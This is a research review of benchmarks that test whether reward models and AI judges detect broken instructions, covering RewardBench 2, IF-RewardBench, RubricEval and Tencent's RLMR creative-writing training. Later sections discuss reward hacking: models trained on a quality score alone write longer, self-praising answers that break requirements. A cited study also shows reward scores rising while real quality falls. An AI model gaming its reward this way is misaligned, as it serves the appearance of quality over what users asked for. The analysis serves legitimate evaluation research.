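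A grader's average over the six areas can hide this weakness. Claude Opus 4 averaged 76.5, among the ten best in the table. Malik and colleagues also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on several other tests. A model's average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average result on those tests, but the correlation was weaker for IFEval, the test of hard requirements.

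The paper's introduction still puts leading models below 40% on Precise Instruction Following, although its table gives 66.3% for the best one. Much of the mismatch arises because RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, a month before *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced the grader that scored 66.3%. But the introduction's claim was already imprecise in June. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists scores for twelve leading earlier graders, and only two were below 40%. The highest, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.3%. It would be more accurate to say that conventional reward models scored below 50% until the new Skywork models arrived.

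The developers trained those new models on 26 million comparisons, which they selected using human checking and AI annotation. Better data can't be the whole explanation for the 66.3%, because a Qwen model of the same size (8 billion parameters) scored only about 50% after training on the same comparisons. Size doesn't explain it either. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on several combinations of base model and dataset, and the best version of each scored between 31.9% and 45.0%. With the same training data, a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 41.9% and the 8-billion version reached 44.4%. That difference could easily be chance with only 160 prompts, but there is no sign that the larger model had an advantage.

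### A larger test with the same kind of label

Each prompt in this set counts for more than half a point, so a larger sample is a useful check. Frick, Li and colleagues had already built one in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), as part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a collection of tests meant to predict how useful a reward model will be in training. For the part that uses IFEval, four language models each wrote 32 answers per prompt, and IFEval's checkers marked each one right or wrong. The team dropped prompts on which nearly all the answers passed or nearly all failed. From each remaining group, they drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer by the same model. Wen and colleagues count 2,560 pairs in total.

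The wrong answers are therefore mistakes that a model made on its own, much like those in best-of-N selection. The reward models and AI judges chose the right answer in 54% to 64% of pairs, where guessing would score 50%. A baseline based only on length got 52%, so simply preferring long answers made little difference. The judges' general ability didn't transfer to this task. With one of its two prompts, Claude 3.5 picked the correct solution in 86% of the pairs from a mathematics test but the compliant answer in only 58% of the IFEval pairs.

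Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B took all three of these later tests, which makes it possible to compare them despite their different chance levels. Suppose a grader either recognises the compliant answer or guesses. The share of cases in which it recognises the answer is then

share recognised = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

For the Tsinghua pairs with one violation, this gives (56.1 − 50) / 50, or about 12%. The IFEval pairs give 8%, from an accuracy of 54%, and RewardBench 2 gives 20%. The method is crude, because a grader may rule out one or two wrong answers and guess among the rest. But all three estimates, from tests built by different teams, indicate that this reward model's scores hardly reflected a single broken requirement.

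### Newer scores, with and without guidance

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested more recent judges on RewardBench 2. They used 100 of the 160 Precise Instruction Following prompts to develop written guidance for the judge and kept the other 60 for testing. The guidance covers how to compare answers and what to prioritise, and it stays the same for every request in the area. A language model drafted it from the judge's earlier verdicts and the correct labels. For the final version, the team generated several drafts and kept the one that worked best on the 100 prompts.

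| Judge | No guidance | Simple guidance | Guidance selected from several drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 33.3 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 38.3 | 40.6 |

The gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is large, even allowing for the margin of error of about 11 points on each score from using 60 prompts. Its weights didn't change, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed. When asked only for the best answer, it either didn't check the requirement or didn't base its verdict on the result. The scores are consistent with either explanation. GPT-4 had responded similarly to the LLMBar rules three years earlier. The Qwen models are weaker and gained less, perhaps because they more often failed to identify the compliant answer even when they checked.

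Some of the improvement may be specific to this test. The guidance came from prompts in the same set, so the judge could have learned from it that compliance always decides the label there. Criteria that the judge wrote itself, without seeing any labels, helped less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 56.7 when it drafted new criteria for each request.

The same table lists an even higher score, 89.89 for a specialised judge with guidance, but this appears to be a misprint. The average that Yue and colleagues report for that row is correct only if the score is about 58.9.

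### What a high score would mean

In RewardBench 2 and the IFEval pairs, the right and wrong answers come from the same model and should be about equally polished. The same is true of the Tsinghua pairs, although nobody checked their polish separately. Even a small penalty for the violation is then usually enough for the compliant answer to win, so a score close to chance means that the grader failed to detect the violations or gave them almost no weight. For AI judges that choose badly without guidance, failure to detect the violation is the more plausible explanation, because a judge that had detected it would have little else to base its choice on.

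A high score is less informative. A judge that uses the emoji rule only to break ties could get every prompt right, yet still prefer a much more polished answer that violates a requirement elsewhere. RewardBench 2 can't detect that a judge penalises violations too lightly in this way, because Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided conflicts between polish and compliance.

LLMBar pits polish against compliance, but it has no matching pairs in which the wrong answer is equally off target and less polished. When a judge chooses the wrong answer, it may have missed the fault, or detected it and still preferred the more polished answer. The best clue is the effect of the added rules on GPT-4, which suggests that both happened. None of the four tests has all three things needed to show whether polish outweighs a hard requirement: polished wrong answers like LLMBar's, violations that code can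 confirm, and a second version of each pair with the polish held equal.

LLMBar and RewardBench 2 may also have become too easy for strong judges. Wen and colleagues compared five judges on several tests in 2026 and described these two as "approaching saturation", the point at which scores are too high to separate good judges well. But they measured accuracy on pairs of answers, even for RewardBench 2, and judging a pair is easier than picking one answer out of four. A judge that is right in 90% of pairs has to win three comparisons to find the compliant answer among four. If its errors were independent, it would succeed about 73% of the time, close to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score with guidance. A judge can therefore score near the ceiling on pairs and still make a fair number of errors in best-of-4 selection.

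High scores on LLMBar would mean that the polish that misled ChatGPT in 2023 no longer misleads strong judges in most cases, at least when the polished answer misses the point of the request. High scores on RewardBench 2 are evidence that judges have become better at detecting broken requirements, but not that they would choose a compliant answer over a much more polished one that breaks a requirement.

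## IF-RewardBench: judging requirements one at a time

IF-RewardBench, a 2026 test by Wen and colleagues, has human-verified verdicts on whether each answer meets each requirement. Researchers can use these to check a grader's verdicts on individual requirements as well as its rankings, which is useful because a wrong choice between two answers doesn't show which requirement the grader overlooked. The test covers 842 requests and 6,011 answers from 16 models, with an average of 5.4 requirements per request.

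### From verdicts to preferences

The team collected about 24,600 requests from real applications, from 14 existing benchmarks, and by having a language model add requirements to simpler requests. After filtering these, the team used a language model to split each request into a checklist, which people then corrected. One model wrote eight answers to each request. If the source benchmark supplied a script for checking a requirement, the team ran it. Otherwise, two annotators independently judged each answer against the requirement, and an inspector re-examined any disagreement.

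One example request is for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses no more than ten different letters, along with a list of those letters. Wen and colleagues show four answers. The verdicts below come from counting the words and letters.

| Answer | Meaningful sentence | At least 8 words | At most 10 letters | Lists the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I see three green trees in the street." | Yes | Yes (8) | Yes (8) | Yes |
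| "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat." | Yes | Yes (8) | No (13) | Yes |
| "She sees bees at the tree." | Yes | No (6) | Yes (7) | No |
| "The brown fox is runing." | Yes, though misspelt | No (5) | No (14) | No |

In its correct ranking, the benchmark places one answer above another only if the first is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. The sentence about trees beats the other three, and the cat and the bees both beat the fox. Neither the cat nor the bees ranks above the other, because the cat sentence meets two requirements that the bees sentence breaks, but uses too many letters. A simple count would instead put the cat ahead by three requirements to two, letting its length and its list make up for the extra letters.

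Two annotators then reviewed each preference, and the team kept the 71.2% that both considered correct and unambiguous, which left 9,145. Of the 842 requests, 393 are single messages, 202 come later in a conversation and 247 involve a system prompt, which holds standing instructions that take priority over the user's.

Many of the requirements concern style or role-play and are not hard requirements. Even a numerical rule can be difficult to check with code. If a prompt asks for ten titles of at most eight words each, for example, a program must first work out which parts of the answer are titles.

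### How many violations judges miss

To test individual verdicts, Wen and colleagues give a judge the checklist and one answer, and ask whether the answer meets each requirement. They report two F1 scores, one for requirements that were met and one for requirements that were broken. Each combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For broken requirements, precision is the share of the judge's reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge reports. Precision and recall for met requirements are defined the same way, using the judge's "met" verdicts.

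Suppose a judge's only mistake in the example is to pass the cat sentence on the number of letters. It reports five of the six violations with no false alarms, so its F1 for broken requirements is 2 × 1 × 0.833 / 1.833, or 0.91. Its F1 for met requirements is 0.95. The cat and trees sentences now tie at four out of four, so the judge's scores reproduce only four of the five preferences.

Kendall correlation measures this effect on the ranking. In its simplest form, it is the number of preferences the judge's scores reproduce minus the number they reverse, divided by the total number of preferences. Here it is 4/5, or 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one −1, and a random one about 0. Wen and colleagues use a variant, tau-b, that adjusts for ties.

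Across the benchmark, 74.6% of requirements were met, which makes the F1 score for met requirements easy to inflate. A judge that always answered "met" would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.746 / 1.746, or about 0.85. This figure is approximate because Wen and colleagues calculate F1 for each example and then average the results. The same judge would have an F1 of 0 for broken requirements and would give every answer the same score.

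| Judge | F1, met requirements | F1, broken requirements | Kendall correlation | Estimated share of violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | 32% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 | 46% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 | 83% |
| Always answers "met" | about 0.85 | 0 | no ranking | 100% |

Qwen-2.5-72B scores about the same on met requirements as a judge that never reads the answer. The judges differ much more in the second column.

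The last column is a rough estimate, calculated as if the F1 scores came from one pooled set of verdicts. Out of 1,000 requirements, 254 would be broken. If Gemini-3-Pro caught 151 of them and wrongly failed 39 of the 746 that were met, its F1 scores would be 0.909 and 0.680, almost exactly as published. On this estimate, it misses about two in five violations but wrongly fails only about one in twenty met requirements. Averaging by example could shift these shares by several points, but not enough to close the gap between Gemini and Qwen.

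The human figures come from a separate group of annotators and inspectors. Their estimated miss rate of about a third suggests that some verdicts are debatable or some violations are easy to overlook. Gemini-3-Pro's F1 for broken requirements should therefore be compared with the human score of 0.744 rather than with 1, and that gap is fairly small.

### Checklist judging and overall judging

Wen and colleagues also tested judges without a checklist. They had each judge compare every pair of answers to a request, then converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They instructed the judge to put instruction-following first and not to let length influence it. Reward models scored each answer directly. The table gives the Kendall correlations.

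| Grader | Checklist, all requests | Overall, all requests | Checklist, single messages | Overall, single messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.359 | 0.397 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.149 | 0.052 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | – | 0.133 | – | 0.153 |

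The Skywork model had the highest average among dedicated reward models, at 0.133. If there were no ties, that would mean getting about 57% of the preferences right. The same model had the highest Precise Instruction Following score among the graders compared earlier on RewardBench 2. Unlike the prompts in that comparison, IF-RewardBench requests usually contain several requirements, and two answers may differ on only one of them.

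On average across all requests, every general model in the table did better with a checklist. Wen and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble finding the requirements in a complex request, and the checklist lists them. The results by request type support this explanation. On single messages, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better without the checklist, and GPT-5-mini did equally well with or without it. Their gains came from conversations, where a requirement may date from an earlier turn, and from system prompts.

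Some of the gain on system prompts comes from conflicting instructions, which a checklist resolves by listing only the requirements that apply. Fifty of the system-prompt requests come from a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user often make conflicting demands. In one, the system prompt requires three bullet points and the user asks for five. Gemini-3-Flash listed the conflicts correctly but wrongly gave the user priority and chose the answer with five. On these fifty requests, GLM-4.6 had a correlation of −0.568, far worse than guessing. If each request counts equally, leaving them out would raise its overall-judging score on system prompts from 0.189 to about 0.38, close to its checklist score of 0.409 on the full set.

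The advantage of checklists also didn't carry over to best-of-8 selection. Wen and colleagues collected 300 new requests, had judges pick the best of eight answers to each, and measured the share of requirements that the chosen answer met. Eight of the 12 general models chose better answers with overall judging than with a checklist. GPT-5-mini's choices met 85.7% of requirements with overall judging and 83.8% with a checklist. Ties may explain this, because a judge that misses violations will give several answers full marks, and the team averaged the quality of tied answers. Scores ranged only from 79.6% for the worst judge to 85.7% for the best.

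A checklist also has to be specific. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges could detect omissions in clinical notes. The best judge that scored the whole note reached 0.634, and splitting the judgement into abstract criteria scored lower, at 0.568. Checking about 62 concrete facts gave 0.817, but a list of about 25 items generated from the consultation transcript gave only 0.647. The gain therefore seems to come from naming what should be in the note, and a list that leaves out too many facts loses most of that gain.

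### One requirement per call

Wen and colleagues ask the judge for a separate verdict on each requirement, but it goes through the whole checklist in a single pass. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with making a separate call for each requirement. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met requirements that a judge passes and the share of broken ones that it fails, so a judge that always answered "met" would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with the whole list in one call, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%.

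These gaps may be larger than they would be in ordinary use, because two steps in building the test favour judging each requirement in a separate call. Pan and colleagues first discarded every requirement on which four judges had agreed while marking the full list. They then had the judges recheck the disputed requirements one at a time, and used the unanimous verdicts as the correct labels for the easier part of the test.

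*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges against human labels for every item, using research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding sessions averaging 49,400. Putting several criteria in one call made little consistent difference to accuracy on the reports. On the coding sessions, all six judges lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

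With one criterion per call, newer judges came close to human accuracy. On the reports, Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, while people averaged 94.5%. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and people scored 90.5%. The team had removed subjective and ambiguous criteria beforehand, so these scores apply only to well-defined checks. They suggest that a strong judge given a clear question misses far fewer violations than the IF-RewardBench results imply.

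### Which violations are hard to detect

The judges in IF-RewardBench generally did better on numerical and format requirements than on style or on staying in a role. Conditional requirements, such as replying in English only if a painting contains an animal, were harder to judge than simple ones. Rankings also became less accurate as the number of requirements grew.

However, not every judge is good at checking numerical and format rules. In RubricEval, o3-mini was right on 87.3% of requirements about form, including quantity limits, format and order, and on 78.5% of those about style. GPT-4o did better on style (74.7%) than on form (67.0%). This may be because o3-mini reasons at length before answering, which gives it a chance to count, while GPT-4o wrote only a short rationale.

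Judging was harder when the answers came from stronger models. Wen and colleagues think this is because those answers are better and vary less in quality. A strong model may break a rule in one sentence of an otherwise careful answer, and that is easy to overlook.

Judges do much better when the violation is deliberate. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) told two strong models to write one answer that met a requirement and another that broke it. Four judges caught 98.1% to 98.8% of the violations but passed only 85% to 91% of the answers that were supposed to comply. Some of those answers may have failed the requirement, since the team inspected only a subset by hand. The requirements were also easier to judge than most, because the team had dropped any on which AI judges often disagreed. Even so, near-perfect detection of deliberate violations suggests that judges should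 be tested on mistakes that models make while trying to comply.

*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) provides such a test, using proposals that models developed over several turns. On 486 checks marked by both people and an AI judge, people marked 12.6% of the requirements as not satisfied and the judge marked 5.3%. Across a larger set of checks, the judge also classed 450 of the 470 failures it found as "stretched" and 20 as "violated", while people classed 59 of their 106 as violated. The two sets of checks differ, so the proportions aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the judge misses some violations and often penalises others too lightly by labelling them "stretched".

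### Reasoning and repeated votes

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by switching off the thinking mode of two judges. They also had each judge assess each case several times and took the majority verdict. These are the Kendall correlations.

| Setting | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, overall | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.106 |
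| Thinking, one vote | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Thinking, three votes | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
| Thinking, five votes | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| Thinking, nine votes | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

Thinking helped GLM-4.6 far more with a checklist than without one. In RubricEval, writing a rationale likewise raised balanced accuracy by 6.7 to 9.0 points. On LLMBar, however, asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict made it less accurate. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible explanation. It compared the same Qwen3 models with and without reasoning and found the largest gains in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to verify steps. On other tasks the gains were small, and accuracy sometimes fell because the reasoning brought in irrelevant considerations. A checklist gives the judge something definite to verify, while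 an open comparison leaves more room for its reasoning to favour the more impressive answer.

Voting also helped. It added less than thinking did when the judges used a checklist, but slightly more when they judged responses overall. Neither judge improved meaningfully after five votes, and most of the gain on the research reports and coding sessions also came within three to five votes. Repeated voting averages out random variation, but if a judge consistently overlooks the thirteen letters in the cat sentence, every vote will contain the same mistake.

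Different models make different mistakes, but a majority vote among them can still be less accurate than the best single judge. When Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the same criteria, their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding sessions. Pan and colleagues took a majority vote among four judges from several model families. On the requirements that the four disagreed about, the vote was right 69.5% of the time, while the best single judge, o3, was right 79.9% of the time. When all four agreed, their verdict was right 96.6% of the time.

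### Why the benchmark can't put a price on polish

IF-RewardBench is designed to keep polish from affecting the results. As in RewardBench 2, all the answers to a request come from the same model. During the final review, annotators removed pairs in which the answers differed greatly in style, format or writing quality, or in which the less compliant answer was better written. Length is also balanced, since the more compliant answer is longer in 49.35% of the remaining pairs.

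Apart from the conflicts between system and user, a low score for overall judging therefore suggests that the judge missed violations or gave them almost no weight. The checklist test separates these two failures more clearly, because the judge answers yes or no on each requirement, and an answer's other merits shouldn't affect that verdict. A judge can still notice a shortfall and excuse it. In the study of reports and coding sessions, one of the two main types of error was accepting partial evidence as if it satisfied the whole criterion.

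The same design makes it impossible to measure how much polish outweighs a violation, because annotators removed the pairs that would show it. The final review discarded 28.8% of candidate pairs, but Wen and colleagues don't report how many of these were removed because the worse answer had better prose.

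## Creative writing at Tencent: training on a quality score alone and with penalties

A benchmark can show that a grader prefers the wrong answer, but not what a model learns from that grader. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese technology company Tencent trained language models to write letters, stories, slogans and business documents. One run used a quality score alone, and others added penalties for broken requirements.

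The paper's opening example is a request for an advertising slogan for extreme sports equipment that starts with the letter X and has at most 15 words. One answer, "Xtreme gear for fearless souls - conquer every mountain, wave, and sky with confidence", has 13 words. The other begins "eXperience the ultimate rush" and has 16 words, so it breaks both rules. The reward model gives the first slogan 8.9 and the second 9.0.

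Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.1 means a rater would pick the second slogan only 52.5% of the time. GRPO can turn this small lead into a strong signal because it divides by the spread of scores in the group. If the two slogans were the whole group, the one that breaks the rules would get an advantage of +1 and the other −1, exactly as if their scores had been 9 and 1. In a larger group, the effect depends on how the other answers score.

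### Training on the quality score alone

The writing reward model was trained on 200,000 comparisons in which people picked the better answer based on quality, adherence to the request, style and experience. Answers that broke a requirement should therefore have lost some votes, although each vote combined all four criteria.

Liao and colleagues used this reward model to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with GRPO. The run was short, with 68 updates and eight answers per request. They then compared the model with its starting version on four tests:

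- WritingBench, which Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *WritingBench*, built from 1,239 writing requests. A language model writes five criteria for each request, and a judge (here Claude Sonnet 4) marks each one out of 10.
- WriteEval, Tencent's own set of 890 Chinese writing tasks. Claude Opus 4 compares each answer with a reference, which human experts had picked as the best of six strong models' attempts. Win rates are therefore low.
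- ComplexBench, which Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built from 1,150 requests with 5,306 yes-or-no questions about them. The score is the share of questions with the answer "yes".
- IFEval, scored by the share of prompts on which the model meets every requirement under the strict check.

| Reward used to train Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
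|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Compliance check only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |

Training on the writing score alone improved both writing results and lowered both compliance results. The new WritingBench score is 7.05 in the table of the 2025 *RLMR* preprint and in the text of the published version, but 6.35 in the preprint's text.

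The drop on IFEval is small, at about 16 of the 541 prompts. Both versions of the model answered the same prompts, so the drop's statistical significance depends on how many results changed in either direction. If fewer than about 65 changed, a net loss of 16 would be hard to attribute to chance, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

The fall on ComplexBench is more than twice as large and corresponds to over 300 questions. The weakness of this result is the marking, since an AI judge answers most of the questions. Wen and colleagues found that rules could settle only 17% of a sample of 200 requests. But a judge that favours polish should have been lenient towards a model that had just learned to write more impressively, so this bias is unlikely to explain the fall.

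Liao and colleagues blame the decline on longer answers. The average answer grew to more than 1,400 tokens during training, and long answers easily break word limits or fail to meet a request for brevity. In one example, the user asked for a concise message from a chief executive for a staff handbook, and the model trained on the writing score alone wrote a long speech about dreams, lighthouses and starry skies.

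*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports a similar effect in a different model. Answers from training on a single writing score were 45% longer than those from training on a reward based on pairwise comparisons, and contained about seven times as much text explaining or praising the answer itself.

Liao and colleagues call this reward hacking and argue that the model learned to exploit the reward model instead of writing better. Their table only partly supports this, because two other AI judges also rated the writing as improved. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which covers creative writing and clinical counselling, gives clearer evidence. When a reward model was the only source of reward, the scores it gave kept rising while quality on a separate benchmark began to fall. Tencent's run may have been too short to reach that point.

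### Do other reward models lower compliance?

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found a similar trade-off with general-purpose reward models. The team sampled pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had a reward model choose the winner of each pair. They then trained Qwen directly on these pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation) to make the winners more likely than the losers.

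When Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B chose the winners, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test with an AI judge, rose from 33.5% to 44.8%, but its strict IFEval score fell from 72.5% to 68.0%. When another reward model, ArmoRM, chose them, the win rate rose to 37.6% and the IFEval score fell to 70.2%.

IFEval's loose score ignores formatting marks and a stray first or last line. After the training with Skywork, the loose score was 75.8%, slightly above its starting value of 75.0%, but the gap between the loose and strict scores had grown from 2.5 to 7.8 points. Many of the new failures therefore probably came from the polish itself, such as added bold text or an extra opening or closing line.

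In the same experiments, training the model to imitate a larger model's answers lowered the strict score further, to 64.1%, so reward models aren't the only thing that can cause such a drop. Scoring the pairs against a checklist written for each request kept the score at 72.6%. According to the paper, slight differences on IFEval are likely to be noise. On InFoBench, where an AI judge marks the requirements, both reward models improved the results.

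Training on some reward models even raises compliance. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two small models on the scores of a newer Skywork reward model. They measured compliance on Multi-IF, which checks answers with code, and on SysBench, where an AI judge checks whether answers follow a system prompt.

| Model | Multi-IF, first turn | SysBench, requirements met |
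|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.1% → 75.3% | 60.3% → 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.1% → 75.6% | 60.1% → 77.0% |

The reward model belongs to the same family as the one that did best on precise requirements in the RewardBench 2 comparison. A language model had also added extra requirements to every training request, which may have made compliance affect the scores more. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, but it shows that training on a quality score need not lower compliance.

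### Rewarding only compliance

Tencent used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to check compliance. It lists the requirements in a request and judges each one, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. Liao and colleagues chose this all-or-nothing rule because they regard partial compliance in creative writing as failure. The rule also prevents the model being trained from making up for one broken requirement by meeting others.

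Training on this verdict alone raised the ComplexBench score by 9 points, to 83.94%, but the writing got worse. The WritingBench score fell from 6.14 to 5.73, and the model won about 11 of the 890 WriteEval comparisons, compared with 35 before training.

IFEval also fell slightly, by about three prompts. Rewarding only compliance therefore produced a large gain on ComplexBench, which is marked mostly by an AI judge, but none on IFEval, which is marked by code. The model may have learned what convinces an AI judge, since ComplexBench and the training reward both use a language model to work through a list of requirements. Alternatively, IFEval may be too different from the training tasks, because many of its requirements, such as replying in JSON or entirely in lowercase, have little to do with letters and stories.

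### A penalty that depends on the group

RLMR ("reinforcement learning with mixed rewards") keeps the writing score and deducts points from every answer that fails the verifier. It sets the deduction separately for each group of answers, just large enough to put all the failing ones below the group's average. GRPO then makes the failing answers less likely.

Suppose a group has n answers and k of them fail. Let Σr be the sum of the original writing scores and r_max the highest score among the failing answers. Deducting δ points from each failing answer lowers the mean to (Σr − kδ)/n. For the best-written failing answer to end up at least γ points below the new mean, we need

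r_max − δ ≤ (Σr − kδ)/n − γ

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (n × r_max + n × γ − Σr) / (n − k)

The other failing answers scored no higher than r_max, so they also fall below the mean. Liao and colleagues generally set the margin γ to 0.5.

In the paper's worked example, three answers score 8, 8 and 3, a total of 19. The second answer fails the check, so it must score below the mean by a margin of at least 1 point. The smallest penalty that achieves this is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, and the mean falls to 5, exactly 1 point above the failing answer.

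The four delivery messages discussed earlier scored 8, 6, 5 and 5. For these scores, the formula gives a threshold of 2.67 without a margin, as before, and 3.33 with a margin of 0.5.

The penalty grows when more of the answers fail, because lowering the failing answers' scores also lowers the mean. In a group of eight where failing answers score 8 before the penalty and compliant ones score 6, the penalty is 2.57 if one answer fails and 6 if seven fail.

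If all eight answers fail, no penalty works. The formula divides by zero, because n − k is 0. Deducting the same amount from every answer lowers the mean equally, so the advantages stay the same and training would reinforce the best-written violation. Liao and colleagues therefore discard such groups, so the model learns nothing from a requirement it never meets, as with a simple pass-or-fail reward. They also discard groups in which every score is very high or very low, and replace the discarded groups with new requests.

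The formula doesn't rank every compliant answer above every failing one. In the worked example, the third answer meets the requirements but gets 3 points, while the failing answer gets 4. Their advantages are −0.93 and −0.46, so training discourages the dull but compliant answer more than the well-written one that fails. The paper says that compliant answers receive positive advantages, but the third answer's advantage is negative. Polish can still offset part of the penalty, though never enough to lift a detected violation above the average.

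The study's main alternative gives equal weight to the writing score (rescaled to between 0 and 1) and the verdict (0 or 1) and averages them. It has the opposite weakness. A failing answer gets at most 0.5 and a compliant one at least 0.5, so a failing answer never outranks a compliant one. But when most answers in a group fail, the group's average reward is low, and the best-written failing answer may score above it.

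### Violations that the verifier misses

The guarantee covers only violations that the verifier detects. If the verifier had missed the violation in the second answer of the worked example, the scores would have stayed at 8, 8 and 3, and training would have reinforced that answer as strongly as the compliant one.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which did badly on IF-RewardBench, misses many violations. *IF-CRITIC* also tested it, using four other sets of requests and a different prompt from Tencent's. When the model worked through a whole checklist in one call, its F1 score was 0.85 to 0.91 for requirements that were met, but only 0.28 to 0.55 for broken ones. These scores imply that it missed roughly 60% to 83% of violations.

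By the same rough calculation, more than four in five of the violations that the verifier reported were real. This may explain how such a poor verifier could still help. Most of its penalties fall on answers that deserve them, and the effect adds up over thousands of groups, although training does little to correct the mistakes that the verifier consistently overlooks.

Word limits should be the easiest case to improve. The verifier's prompt has a slot for a word count from an outside program, which the verifier must rely on if it is present. In the version Liao and colleagues print, the slot contains "NULL", so the verifier must judge the length itself. The ComplexBench study suggests that an outside check would help considerably. On questions a rule could settle, GPT-4 agreed with people 82.0% of the time on its own and 95.4% of the time when combined with rules.

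### Results against equal weighting

Liao and colleagues compared RLMR with equal weighting on four models. On Qwen2.5-32B, they also ran it without discarding any groups.

| Model | Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Equal weights | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RLMR, no groups discarded | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
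| Qwen2.5-32B | RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Equal weights | 6.43 | 10.22% | 74.78% | 85.58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | RLMR | 7.81 | 17.18% | 80.21% | 87.79% |
| Qwen3-8B | Equal weights | 7.61 | 26.64% | 77.16% | 83.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | RLMR | 8.13 | 31.69% | 82.01% | 86.43% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Equal weights | 5.68 | 1.46% | 53.91% | 56.38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | RLMR | 7.41 | 3.57% | 52.35% | 60.94% |

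The full version of RLMR did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons. It scored 1.56 points lower on ComplexBench with the DeepSeek model, although the paper claims an advantage on every model and benchmark. The four gains on IFEval range from 2.2 to 4.6 points. Any one of them could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain all four.

Part of the advantage comes from discarding groups, which the equal-weight runs apparently didn't do. On Qwen2.5-32B, the penalty alone improved WritingBench by 0.21 points over equal weighting, and discarding groups added another 0.59. But the penalty produced most of the compliance gain on ComplexBench and all of it on IFEval. The study tried only one fixed weighting, so a different weight might have closed some of the gap.

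RLMR also scored higher on WritingBench than training on the writing score alone (7.93 against 7.05), even though its penalties divert training from the writing score. One reason may be that WritingBench doesn't measure writing quality separately from compliance. Wu and colleagues count 342 requests with format requirements and 214 with length requirements, and the criteria for a request can include them. A model that keeps to the requested length can therefore gain marks for writing. The penalties may also have limited the growth in length, which would help both writing quality and compliance.

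### What human readers preferred

Most of these writing scores come from AI judges, so the human evaluation is an important check. Annotators rated answers to 200 WriteEval tasks for instruction following, content quality and overall performance. RLMR got full marks for instruction following most often. The model trained only on the writing score got fewer satisfactory ratings than the mixed approaches, even for content quality. In contrast to these human ratings, Claude Opus 4's judgments on WriteEval gave that model more wins than the equal-weight one (7.95% against 6.40%).

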